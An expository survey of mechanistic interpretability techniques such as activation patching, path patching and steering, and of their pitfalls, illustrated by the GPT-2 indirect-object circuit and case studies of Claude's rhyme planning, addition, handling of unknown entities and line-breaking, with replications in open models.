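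Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one recorded on a different prompt, which lets the researcher choose what information to change. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and little else, so it locates the components that deal with the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence would locate the components that store the language of the prompt. Patching won't reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts, even if the model needs it.

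Researchers patch in two directions between a "clean" prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a "corrupted" prompt, which is an altered version. In denoising, they copy a value from the clean run into the corrupted run and check whether the clean answer returns. In noising, they copy a value from the corrupted run into the clean run and check whether the model stops giving the clean answer.

The usual measure for denoising is the share of the lost performance that the patch restores:

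$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, apply this to the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one. Suppose the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and $m$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". With invented numbers, $m$ is 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The researcher copies one layer's output from the clean run into the corrupted run, and $m$ rises to 2.5. The recovery is $(2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75$, or 75%. A recovery of 0% means that the patch had no effect and 100% that it fully restored the clean behaviour, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) explains for its own experiments. Recovery can also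 fall below 0% or exceed 100%.

Noising the same layer could give a very different figure. If $m$ fell only from 4 to 3, the patch would have removed $1/6$, or 17%, of the difference between the prompts. The two results are compatible if other layers also carry the information.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures because components add to the logits, and the same addition can have very different effects on a probability. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the right answer from 27% to 73%, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than two percentage points. But the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model pushes all the logits closer together. In the Paris example, that could move the difference from −2 to 0. The formula would give 33% recovery, although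 the model has recovered nothing. Researchers can catch this by checking the two logits separately.

Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that produces the output and takes its input from A and B:

| How C depends on A and B | Denoising one component finds | Noising one component finds |
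|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

Restoring A has no effect in the first row while B is still corrupted, and corrupting A has no effect in the second while B still works. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss most of a circuit.

"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. Patching a late-layer component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run can restore the answer without showing which components computed it, because that activation already depends on clean input from earlier layers. The corrupted run also still supplies whatever the two prompts share, so the component is sufficient only in combination with that shared information.

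Path patching tests a connection between components rather than a single component. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to separate a head's direct influence on another head from influence that passes through a third. They first record the model's activity on two prompts. They then rerun the original prompt with the sending head's output replaced by its output from the other prompt and every other head frozen, and record the resulting query, key or value of the receiving head. Finally, they run the original prompt again with only that recorded value changed, and let everything after it respond. The MLP layers between the two heads can still respond to the change, so "direct" means only that the influence passes through no other attention head.

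Steering needs no second prompt. The researcher picks a direction $v$ and adds a multiple of it to the activity:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

If steering with a direction changes the output as predicted, the direction can control the behaviour at that strength, but this alone doesn't show that the model normally uses it. Subtracting a direction that is already active is closer to an ablation and can provide evidence that the direction is necessary for the behaviour. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) likewise treats locating a variable and controlling it as separate abilities.

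### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". A simple rule produces it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. These figures compare only the two names. The model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task, measured an accuracy of 79.7%.

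Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the logits with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads in layers 9 and 10, counting from zero, this greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attended to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59 and seemed to copy it. To check whether they copy names in general, the researchers passed names through each head's OV circuit alone. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

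They called these heads name movers and then looked for the heads that influence their queries. Repeating the procedure led them to 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using the previous-token heads' output |
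| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers stop working |

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers' attention away from the word "John" or away from the place where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues tested these two signals separately by patching the heads with activity from altered sentences. Both signals affected the output, but position had the larger effect. Reversing the position information lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. Keeping the position information but using a random name's identity lowered the difference only to 2.45.

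Their interventions had identified the heads that carry the position signal, but they couldn't say exactly what "position" meant. Lengthening the start of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged, which ruled out a simple count from the beginning, and they suspected that the model tracks the distance between the two mentions of "John". In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention layers and found that the signal depends on whether the repeated name came before or after "and". The original experiments could not have separated these possibilities, because every template joined the names with "and".

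Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when the heads in circuit $C$ work normally and every other head's output is replaced with its average, and let $M$ be the full model. The first test, faithfulness, measures how close $F(C)$ is to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance with every MLP layer intact. When the researchers ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads don't fully explain how the model does it.

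Faithfulness turned out to be a weak test. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. Leaving out heads that work against the right answer makes a circuit look better, a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda regard as unsolved.

The second test, completeness, is stricter. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the full model equally, so

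$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the model had two redundant circuits and the researchers had found only one, removing that one would ruin their circuit but leave the model working. Nobody can test all subsets of 26 heads, since there are about 67 million. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for subsets that would make the gap large, they found one with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test, and the sets of heads responsible had no obvious interpretation.

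The third test, minimality, checks whether each head in the circuit matters, at least after some others are removed. Every head passed, but some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, as proposed, then repeating the indirect object in new text should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone is unlikely to have caused the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

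### Heads that compensate for an ablation

Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the backup heads. They removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed other heads doing the same job, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Some later heads now contributed much more to the right answer, and the negative heads reduced its score less. The researchers guessed that the model had learned to tolerate missing parts because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

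Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes an ablated component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite another study in which the compensation made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would seem to add only 0.6. Kadem and Zheng point to a similar ambiguity with ordinary redundancy. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one, so neither head has a single level of importance that an experiment could measure.

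One remedy is to measure a head's direct effect while holding the other heads fixed, so that they can't compensate. Path patching identified the name movers this way, even though the model performed nearly as well without them. Another remedy is to ablate suspected substitutes together. Patching heads one at a time is less reliable. Zhang and Nanda did this on the same task, using the logit difference, and detected only one of the three name movers.

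Even with these remedies, researchers still have to decide whether a backup head belongs in the explanation. Wang and colleagues included eight heads with an effect size above 2% after the ablation, and they acknowledge that the cutoff was arbitrary. Before the ablation, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Someone explaining how the model answers an ordinary prompt could reasonably leave most of them out, but someone trying to disable the behaviour has to account for them.

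### Activity outside the normal range

An intervention can also push a model into a state that no text would produce. The model's response may then reflect this disruption more than how the model normally works. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that zero ablation produces such states by construction.

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting prompts. One replaced a key phrase with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other added large random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, a technique from earlier work on where models store facts. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls a fact. With the replacement phrase, the peak was not prominent. Across their settings, the peaks from noise were two to five times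 as high as those from replacement.

On the indirect-object task, noise even made one of the duplicate-token heads appear to hurt performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's normal attention pattern largely disappeared under noise. They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that noise always exaggerates effects, since the replacement method produced sharper peaks in some arithmetic tasks. Still, the reversed sign of this head's effect is a good reason to suspect the noise.

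They recommend corrupted prompts that are themselves ordinary text. This only partly solves the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, points out that a value copied from one ordinary prompt may be incompatible with the context of another. It suggests patching unrelated states as a control. If an unrelated patch of similar size changes the answer as much, the original result is not specific to the proposed mechanism.

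The Dallas experiments carry a similar risk, because the interventions set transcoder features to negative values, which they never take on their own. A drop in the probability of "Austin" is weak evidence by itself, because many kinds of damage could cause it. The answer "Sacramento" after the swap with California is much harder to explain as the result of damage.

### Patches that open a dormant path

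Patching a whole component swaps everything it carries. To swap a single feature, researchers can patch along one direction $v$ of unit length and leave the rest of the activity alone:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v,$$

where $h'$ is the activity on the other prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output exactly as expected through a path that the model doesn't normally use.

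Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The second value is always zero, so the output is $x$ and comes entirely from the third. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. If we patch the activity for the input 5 into the run for the input 1, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has used the difference between the inputs in the first value to change the second, which affects the output but is normally zero. A researcher who saw the output change to 5 would wrongly conclude that this direction stores the input.

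The same thing can happen in a real model. The MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no important role for it. Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal there using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. Patching along the direction they found reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the layer's entire activity increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

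They contrast this with a direction in the residual stream just after layer 8, where removing the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries only lowered the reduction from 140.7% to 127.5%. Values above 100% mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

They advise patching where all the information has to pass, especially in the residual stream, and checking any direction found elsewhere with tests like these. They also warn that a small change to an MLP layer's weights can make a model state a different fact by activating a dormant path, so a successful edit is not evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

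In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They regard the results as facts about how networks represent information. They apply the test to the third hidden value of the toy network, which everyone agrees is genuine. After they remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, the patch produces 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects a correct explanation.

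This counterexample depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length, while the patching formula assumes a length of one. If the direction is rescaled to length one, the patch produces 5 again, but so does the corresponding patch for the illusory direction. Because the toy network has only one output, this version of the test can't distinguish the two directions. The objection is a good reason not to rely on the toy network, but it doesn't justify dismissing the result in GPT-2 small.

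Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the effect is small. Patching the MLP direction changed which name the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, which they would call a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a signal, so a single component that removes almost half of the logit difference still matters. Both readings are defensible. A stronger argument for calling the direction illusory is that Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, and a randomly weighted layer can't have learned to represent the position of a name.

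The two groups agree on where the position signal is. Wu and colleagues searched independently and found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that worked in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the MLP layer. They found that no single attention head in layer 8 was enough. Leaving out either of the layer's two S-inhibition heads hurt the result most, which supports the original circuit. But the signal seems to be spread more widely than a list of a few heads suggests.

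### Effects guaranteed by the procedure

In experiments on attribution graphs, some predictions come true whether or not the graph is right, because of a technique that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues call constrained patching. Some of what a cross-layer transcoder feature writes to later layers already includes those layers' response to what it writes earlier. If researchers added the feature's whole output to the original model and also let the model's own MLP layers respond, they would count the same effect twice, which constrained patching is meant to prevent.

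Constrained patching prevents the double counting. The researchers choose a range of layers and fix each MLP output in that range to its normal value plus whatever the altered features add to it. The MLP layers after the range run normally.

The drawback is that the intervention can't show whether the original MLP layers within the range behave as the graph predicts. Suppose a graph shows a Dallas feature exciting a Texas feature that reads the residual stream inside the range. Suppressing the Dallas feature will then weaken the Texas feature largely because the researchers have inserted the same vectors they used to calculate the edge, so much of the apparent confirmation follows from the calculation itself.

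To get an informative result, researchers can end the range before the layer where the target feature reads the stream, or look at the model's final answer. The final answer is a better test if several layers still run after the range. If the range extended to the last layer, the MLP layers could not respond.

### A benchmark for methods

Each kind of intervention can mislead, so it is hard to tell from separate case studies which methods are better. In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares methods on five models and four tasks, including indirect-object identification.

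The benchmark's first track tests methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the model's components or connections by importance, and the benchmark measures how much of the model's behaviour survives in circuits of different sizes. One score is higher for circuits that perform well, and another is higher for circuits that stay close to the full model, so leaving out heads that work against the right answer doesn't improve the second score. The best methods estimate each component's effect from gradients or train a mask that selects the components to keep.

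The second track involves finding a variable inside a layer's activity. Muratore and Mathis describe one of its tasks, in which a model answers a multiple-choice question and the variable is the position of the correct option. Suppose the options are labeled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The researcher takes the part of the activity proposed to hold the variable and replaces it with the same part from another question, whose fourth option is correct. If the method has found the right part, the model should now answer A, the label of the fourth option. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the expected answer.

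On this track, distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. This is disappointing for sparse autoencoders, although distributed alignment search has the advantage of training on the answers that the swaps should produce. The benchmark shows that sparse autoencoders are a poor way to locate a variable that someone has named in advance, but it doesn't test how well they discover variables that nobody has thought of.

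Muratore and Mathis identify another limit of interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually write out a complete algorithm that the model might follow, but the score uses only the algorithm's answer after a swap. Two algorithms with different internal steps would get the same score if they predicted the same answers. Muratore and Mathis's method doesn't need an algorithm, only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. With the same amount of data and training, it performed about as well as distributed alignment search on the benchmark. So a high score supports the claim that a particular variable is in a particular place, but it is little evidence for the rest of the proposed algorithm.

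### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions that turn an experimental result into a causal conclusion. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where authors usually explain why their data identify a cause rather than just a correlation. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the chosen components include every causal path, the patch does not open a dormant path, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. Self-repair and redundancy threaten the first assumption, the toy network violates the second, and the false recovery of 33% in the Paris example violates the third.

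They want any paper that makes a causal claim to say so in its abstract and name the strategy that supports it. The paper should also list its assumptions in a separate section, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

To show that current practice falls short, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with such a section. Two people reviewed a larger sample of 30 papers and also found none. They judged that 19 to 26 of these papers treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the cause, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. The larger sample is weak evidence because the two people read only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, so they couldn't tell whether a paper discusses its assumptions in the main text. They also often disagreed about what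 counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu acknowledge both limits and say their case doesn't depend on the exact counts.

They use the indirect-object circuit as an example, but their criticism of Wang and colleagues is too harsh. They object that Wang and colleagues never stated that the circuit includes all causal paths and never addressed the possibility of parallel ones. However, the completeness test is meant to detect parallel circuits, and Wang and colleagues reported that their own circuit failed the hardest version of it. A separate section on assumptions would have made that failure harder to overlook, but the search for heads would still have been needed to find it.

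## Four mechanisms found by case study

Researchers at Anthropic have used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, adds two-digit numbers, declines questions about unfamiliar people, and places line breaks in text. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights, so independent tests have to use other models. A failed test alone can't show whether the original finding is wrong or the other model works differently.

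### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected Claude to improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. It could also have planned the line by choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it.

The researchers traced "rabbit" back to the newline token, where features for the sound of "grab it" excited features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had begun the second line. They also traced the word "like" in the middle of that line. The same "rabbit" features contributed to it by exciting features for comparisons, so the planned word seemed to influence the words leading up to the ending as well as the ending itself.

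When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote about "a powerful habit" instead. In another experiment, they suppressed the features for both candidate words and injected one for "green" from a different poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and the final word changed only when they did it at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Claude usually made the rest of the line fit that word. For example, after a first line about boxes of books, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". One of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

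They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other poems, or Claude doesn't always plan. We can't use the 70% figure to determine which, because it shows that Claude can write towards a word planted at the line break, but not how often Claude puts one there itself. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that the test of different token positions used a single poem and that the original paper doesn't report the steering strength.

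Several groups have since looked for the same mechanism in open models. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They searched for a feature that promoted "habit" early on and that, when suppressed, would change the words in between as well as the ending. They found none, and the features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the final word. The same search did find planning in some programming tasks, so the method can detect it.

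Jacopin tested models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, steering at the line break and letting each model write the whole next line. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the steering did not redirect the rhyme. Because these experiments might have used the wrong features, Jacopin also replaced Gemma's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem that differed only in the word to be rhymed. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

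In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran a similar patching experiment on larger models, with five pairs of prompts and 20 samples for each. The table shows how often an intervention at the line break produced the new ending.

| Model | Intervention at the line break | New ending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject a planned word | 70% | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | Patch all layers | 67% | Ma and Rui |
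| Gemma 3, 1B to 12B | Patch all layers | 0–1% | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 2B | Patch all layers | 0.9% | Jacopin |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | Patch all layers | 1–7% | Ma and Rui |
| Llama 3, 1B to 70B | Patch all layers | 0–2% | Ma and Rui |

In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30. Patching just five attention heads there produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, a probe could also read the upcoming rhyme at the line break, but changing the activity there had almost no effect.

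Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models in *What's the plan?* and reached a compatible result. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. So models other than Claude can plan at the line break, but few of those tested do, and size alone doesn't produce this planning.

All 23 models responded to steering on the last word of the first line, and Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal. This experiment is weak evidence for that, because the second line has to rhyme with that word, and changing its representation would also change the ending in a model that doesn't plan ahead. They got better evidence by deleting the first line and the final word of the second, then having the model fill in the final word again. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must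 have been leading towards that rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less of this planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study. Steering changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the steered lines made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original lines did. In their account, the model detects near the end of the second line that a rhyme is due and attends back to the first line. Unlike Maar and colleagues, they left the first line in place during the steering test, and its strong rhyme cue may have hidden a small effect.

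Qwen3 14B does plan over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it activates features for "accountant", which help it choose "an" over "a". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off such features, the models became less likely to choose "an" where it was correct.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude's graph for 36 + 59 contained the parallel paths for approximate size and last digit, rather than a memorised answer. On the size path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for the final digits led to the "6 plus 9" feature and then to one for sums ending in 5. Only one number within five of 92 ends in 5, so together the paths give 95. People learn to add the ones digits, carry the one, and then add the tens, but Claude's graph has no separate carrying step because the rough total already includes the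 ten that a person would carry.

The "6 plus 9" feature is needed because a single feature can't recognise a sum directly. Suppose a feature adds one contribution from the first digit $a$ and another from the second digit $b$, and is active when the total is positive:

$$p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c.$$

Then $p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$. So a feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model has to detect particular pairs first and then combine them.

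Interventions supported the view that the two paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, so only the ones digit changed. The exact wrong digit isn't reliable evidence of what the model computed. The 8 looks like the result of adding 9 to itself, but suppressing the final 9 of 59 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would have given 92.

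The same features are also active in texts that aren't arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", Claude predicted 1998. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Claude had to work out when an observation would end. They don't know how Claude recognises that such texts call for addition.

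When asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the one, but the graph for its answer in that conversation showed the usual two paths. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

Nikankin and colleagues had already found a "bag of heuristics" in other models, made up of individual neurons that each narrow down the answer but don't compute it alone. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) sorts these neurons by the numbers they respond to and promote. For example, it classifies a neuron that promotes "5", "05" and "005" partly by a range (results from 4 to 6) and partly by a pattern of digits.

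Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a more orderly method of addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found that GPT-J, an older open model, represents a number as a point on a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on several circles. On the circle with a period of 10, 36 is six-tenths of a turn from the start and 59 is nine-tenths. Adding these angles gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of 95. In their account, MLP layers 14 to 18 construct the helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. This description has nine parameters, yet at some layers it fits the model's activity better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

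The two accounts overlap. The size component of the helix resembles Claude's approximate path, and the circle with a period of 10 resembles its last-digit path. They differ on how the model computes the sum. The fit to a helix shows what form the sum takes, but a set of memorised digit pairs could also produce a sum in that form. Some of Claude's features, such as one for results that start with 9, also don't correspond to positions on any of the circles. The evidence that a model calculates size and last digit separately is therefore stronger than the evidence that it adds angles.

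### Declining to answer about unknown people

When Claude is asked to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "pickleball". When asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it replies with an apology that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that the chat model declines by default and answers only when something marks the question as one it can answer.

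In the graph for the Batkin question, features common to all chat prompts excited a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names excited the group further. In the graph for the same question about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group. So Claude seems to decline by default in a chat, and to answer when recognising the subject suppresses that default.

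To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question. Claude stopped declining to answer and named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes responded with words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

In a third intervention, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make Claude decline. The "known answer" features may still have outweighed them, but if so, the unfamiliarity of a name has less influence than the diagram implies. The successful interventions also needed much higher activations than normal, which the researchers take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

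Their account still explains one ordinary mistake well. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline. The familiar name had activated them even though Claude didn't have the answer. When the question was about a less famous researcher, those features were inactive and Claude declined without any intervention.

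*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models for 15 kinds of facts about invented subjects, and they frequently made up answers. If these models used the same mechanism, they should have reliably declined. The paper suggests that made-up answers are more likely when a simple linear rule connects subjects to answers, because the rule produces a plausible answer even for a subject the model has never encountered.

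A model may also detect that a subject is invented and still not decline to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activity that perfectly separated real from fake entities. But on questions about fake entities, the direction lowered the logits of words such as "fictional" and raised the logit of "The", a typical start to a made-up answer. In the failed intervention on Claude, a signal that something was unfamiliar also didn't lead the model to decline.

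Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, give almost the opposite account for ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measure a model's preference just before its first word as

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{commit}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x),$$

the highest logit among words that begin an answer minus the highest among words that begin a refusal to guess. A positive value means the model is about to answer, and the sign matched what the models went on to write 97.6% of the time. On average, 27% of unanswerable questions still had a value of zero or more. In these models, the components that favour answering act early, and those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

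They also report that amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, while amplifying the abstaining ones a thousandfold barely reduced unsupported answers. This looks like the pattern in Claude, where causing a hallucination was easier than causing a refusal, but amplifying these abstaining components is a poor test of whether a stronger warning signal would work. The method labels a component as abstaining if switching it off helps to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. By the paper's derivation, such components favour answering more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

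Both accounts may be right about their own models. Claude's default depends on the chat format, as the pickleball answer shows, and its developer trained it to avoid guessing in chats. Nguyen and colleagues also used different questions, including ones with no definite answer and ones with a supporting document removed, where recognising a name wouldn't help.

### Counting characters to break a line

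Many documents wrap their text at a fixed width, so a model that predicts them has to predict where each line ends. Claude receives tokens of different lengths and can't see the layout. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a passage about 50 characters wide whose last line had reached 42 characters. Claude wrote the next word if it was "tin" but started a new line if it was "aluminum", which wouldn't fit.

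The researchers first tried to find the mechanism using probes and patching without an attribution graph, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They used the graph to find the right quantities, which were the current character count, the line width, and the number of characters remaining. This is only one anecdote, but it is a direct example of tracing working after guessing had failed.

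Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in Claude that each respond to a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and overlap with their neighbours. They then averaged the model's activity for every count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variation. Claude therefore does not store the count as a distance along a single direction, even though an ordinary linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

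A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps the vectors for different counts at similar lengths and still separates neighbouring counts. Giving each count its own independent direction would take 150 dimensions. Putting all the counts on one straight line would make neighbours hard to tell apart, unless the vectors for high counts were very long.

The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width, which Claude stores on a similar curve at the previous newline. As a simplified example, suppose both curves were circles, with count $i$ at angle $\omega i$ and width $k$ at angle $\omega k$. An attention head's QK circuit could rotate one circle by a fixed amount, so that its attention score was proportional to

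$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \epsilon)\big).$$

The score would peak when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remained, whatever the line width. If the count and the width were distances along a straight axis, the score would be their product, which grows with the count and has no peak to mark the end of the line.

Claude's curves are more complicated than circles, but its heads do something similar. Before one of these heads transforms them, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 for pairs in which the count is slightly below the width. A single head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate.

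Claude then compares the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real data, a classifier built from this geometry reached an AUC of 0.91, which means it would score a place where a line ends above one where it doesn't about 91% of the time.

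The researchers tested the representation by intervening on it. Removing the dimensions that hold the count made Claude's predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. In the "aluminum" passage, they replaced the average activity for 42 characters with the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

This changed whether Claude predicted a new line, even when only the six dimensions of the curve were altered. The second test is more informative because it shows that the model uses a particular count from these dimensions, not just that it needs them. The researchers also found strings of characters that disrupt the count by diverting the attention of some heads.

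Several heads compute the count together. The outputs of five heads in the first layer predict it with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and using eleven heads across the first two layers raises this to 0.97. Each first-layer head contributes roughly a straight line, and the curve appears only when their outputs are added together. Describing the mechanism as a curve is simpler than listing all the features and connections, but Gurnee and colleagues could describe it this way because they knew which quantity to plot. They expect this to be much harder for concepts that are not simple numbers.

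*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-breaking task on open models and used probes to find where the models represent position. Size alone did not determine how well a model predicted line breaks. The probe evidence is only correlational.

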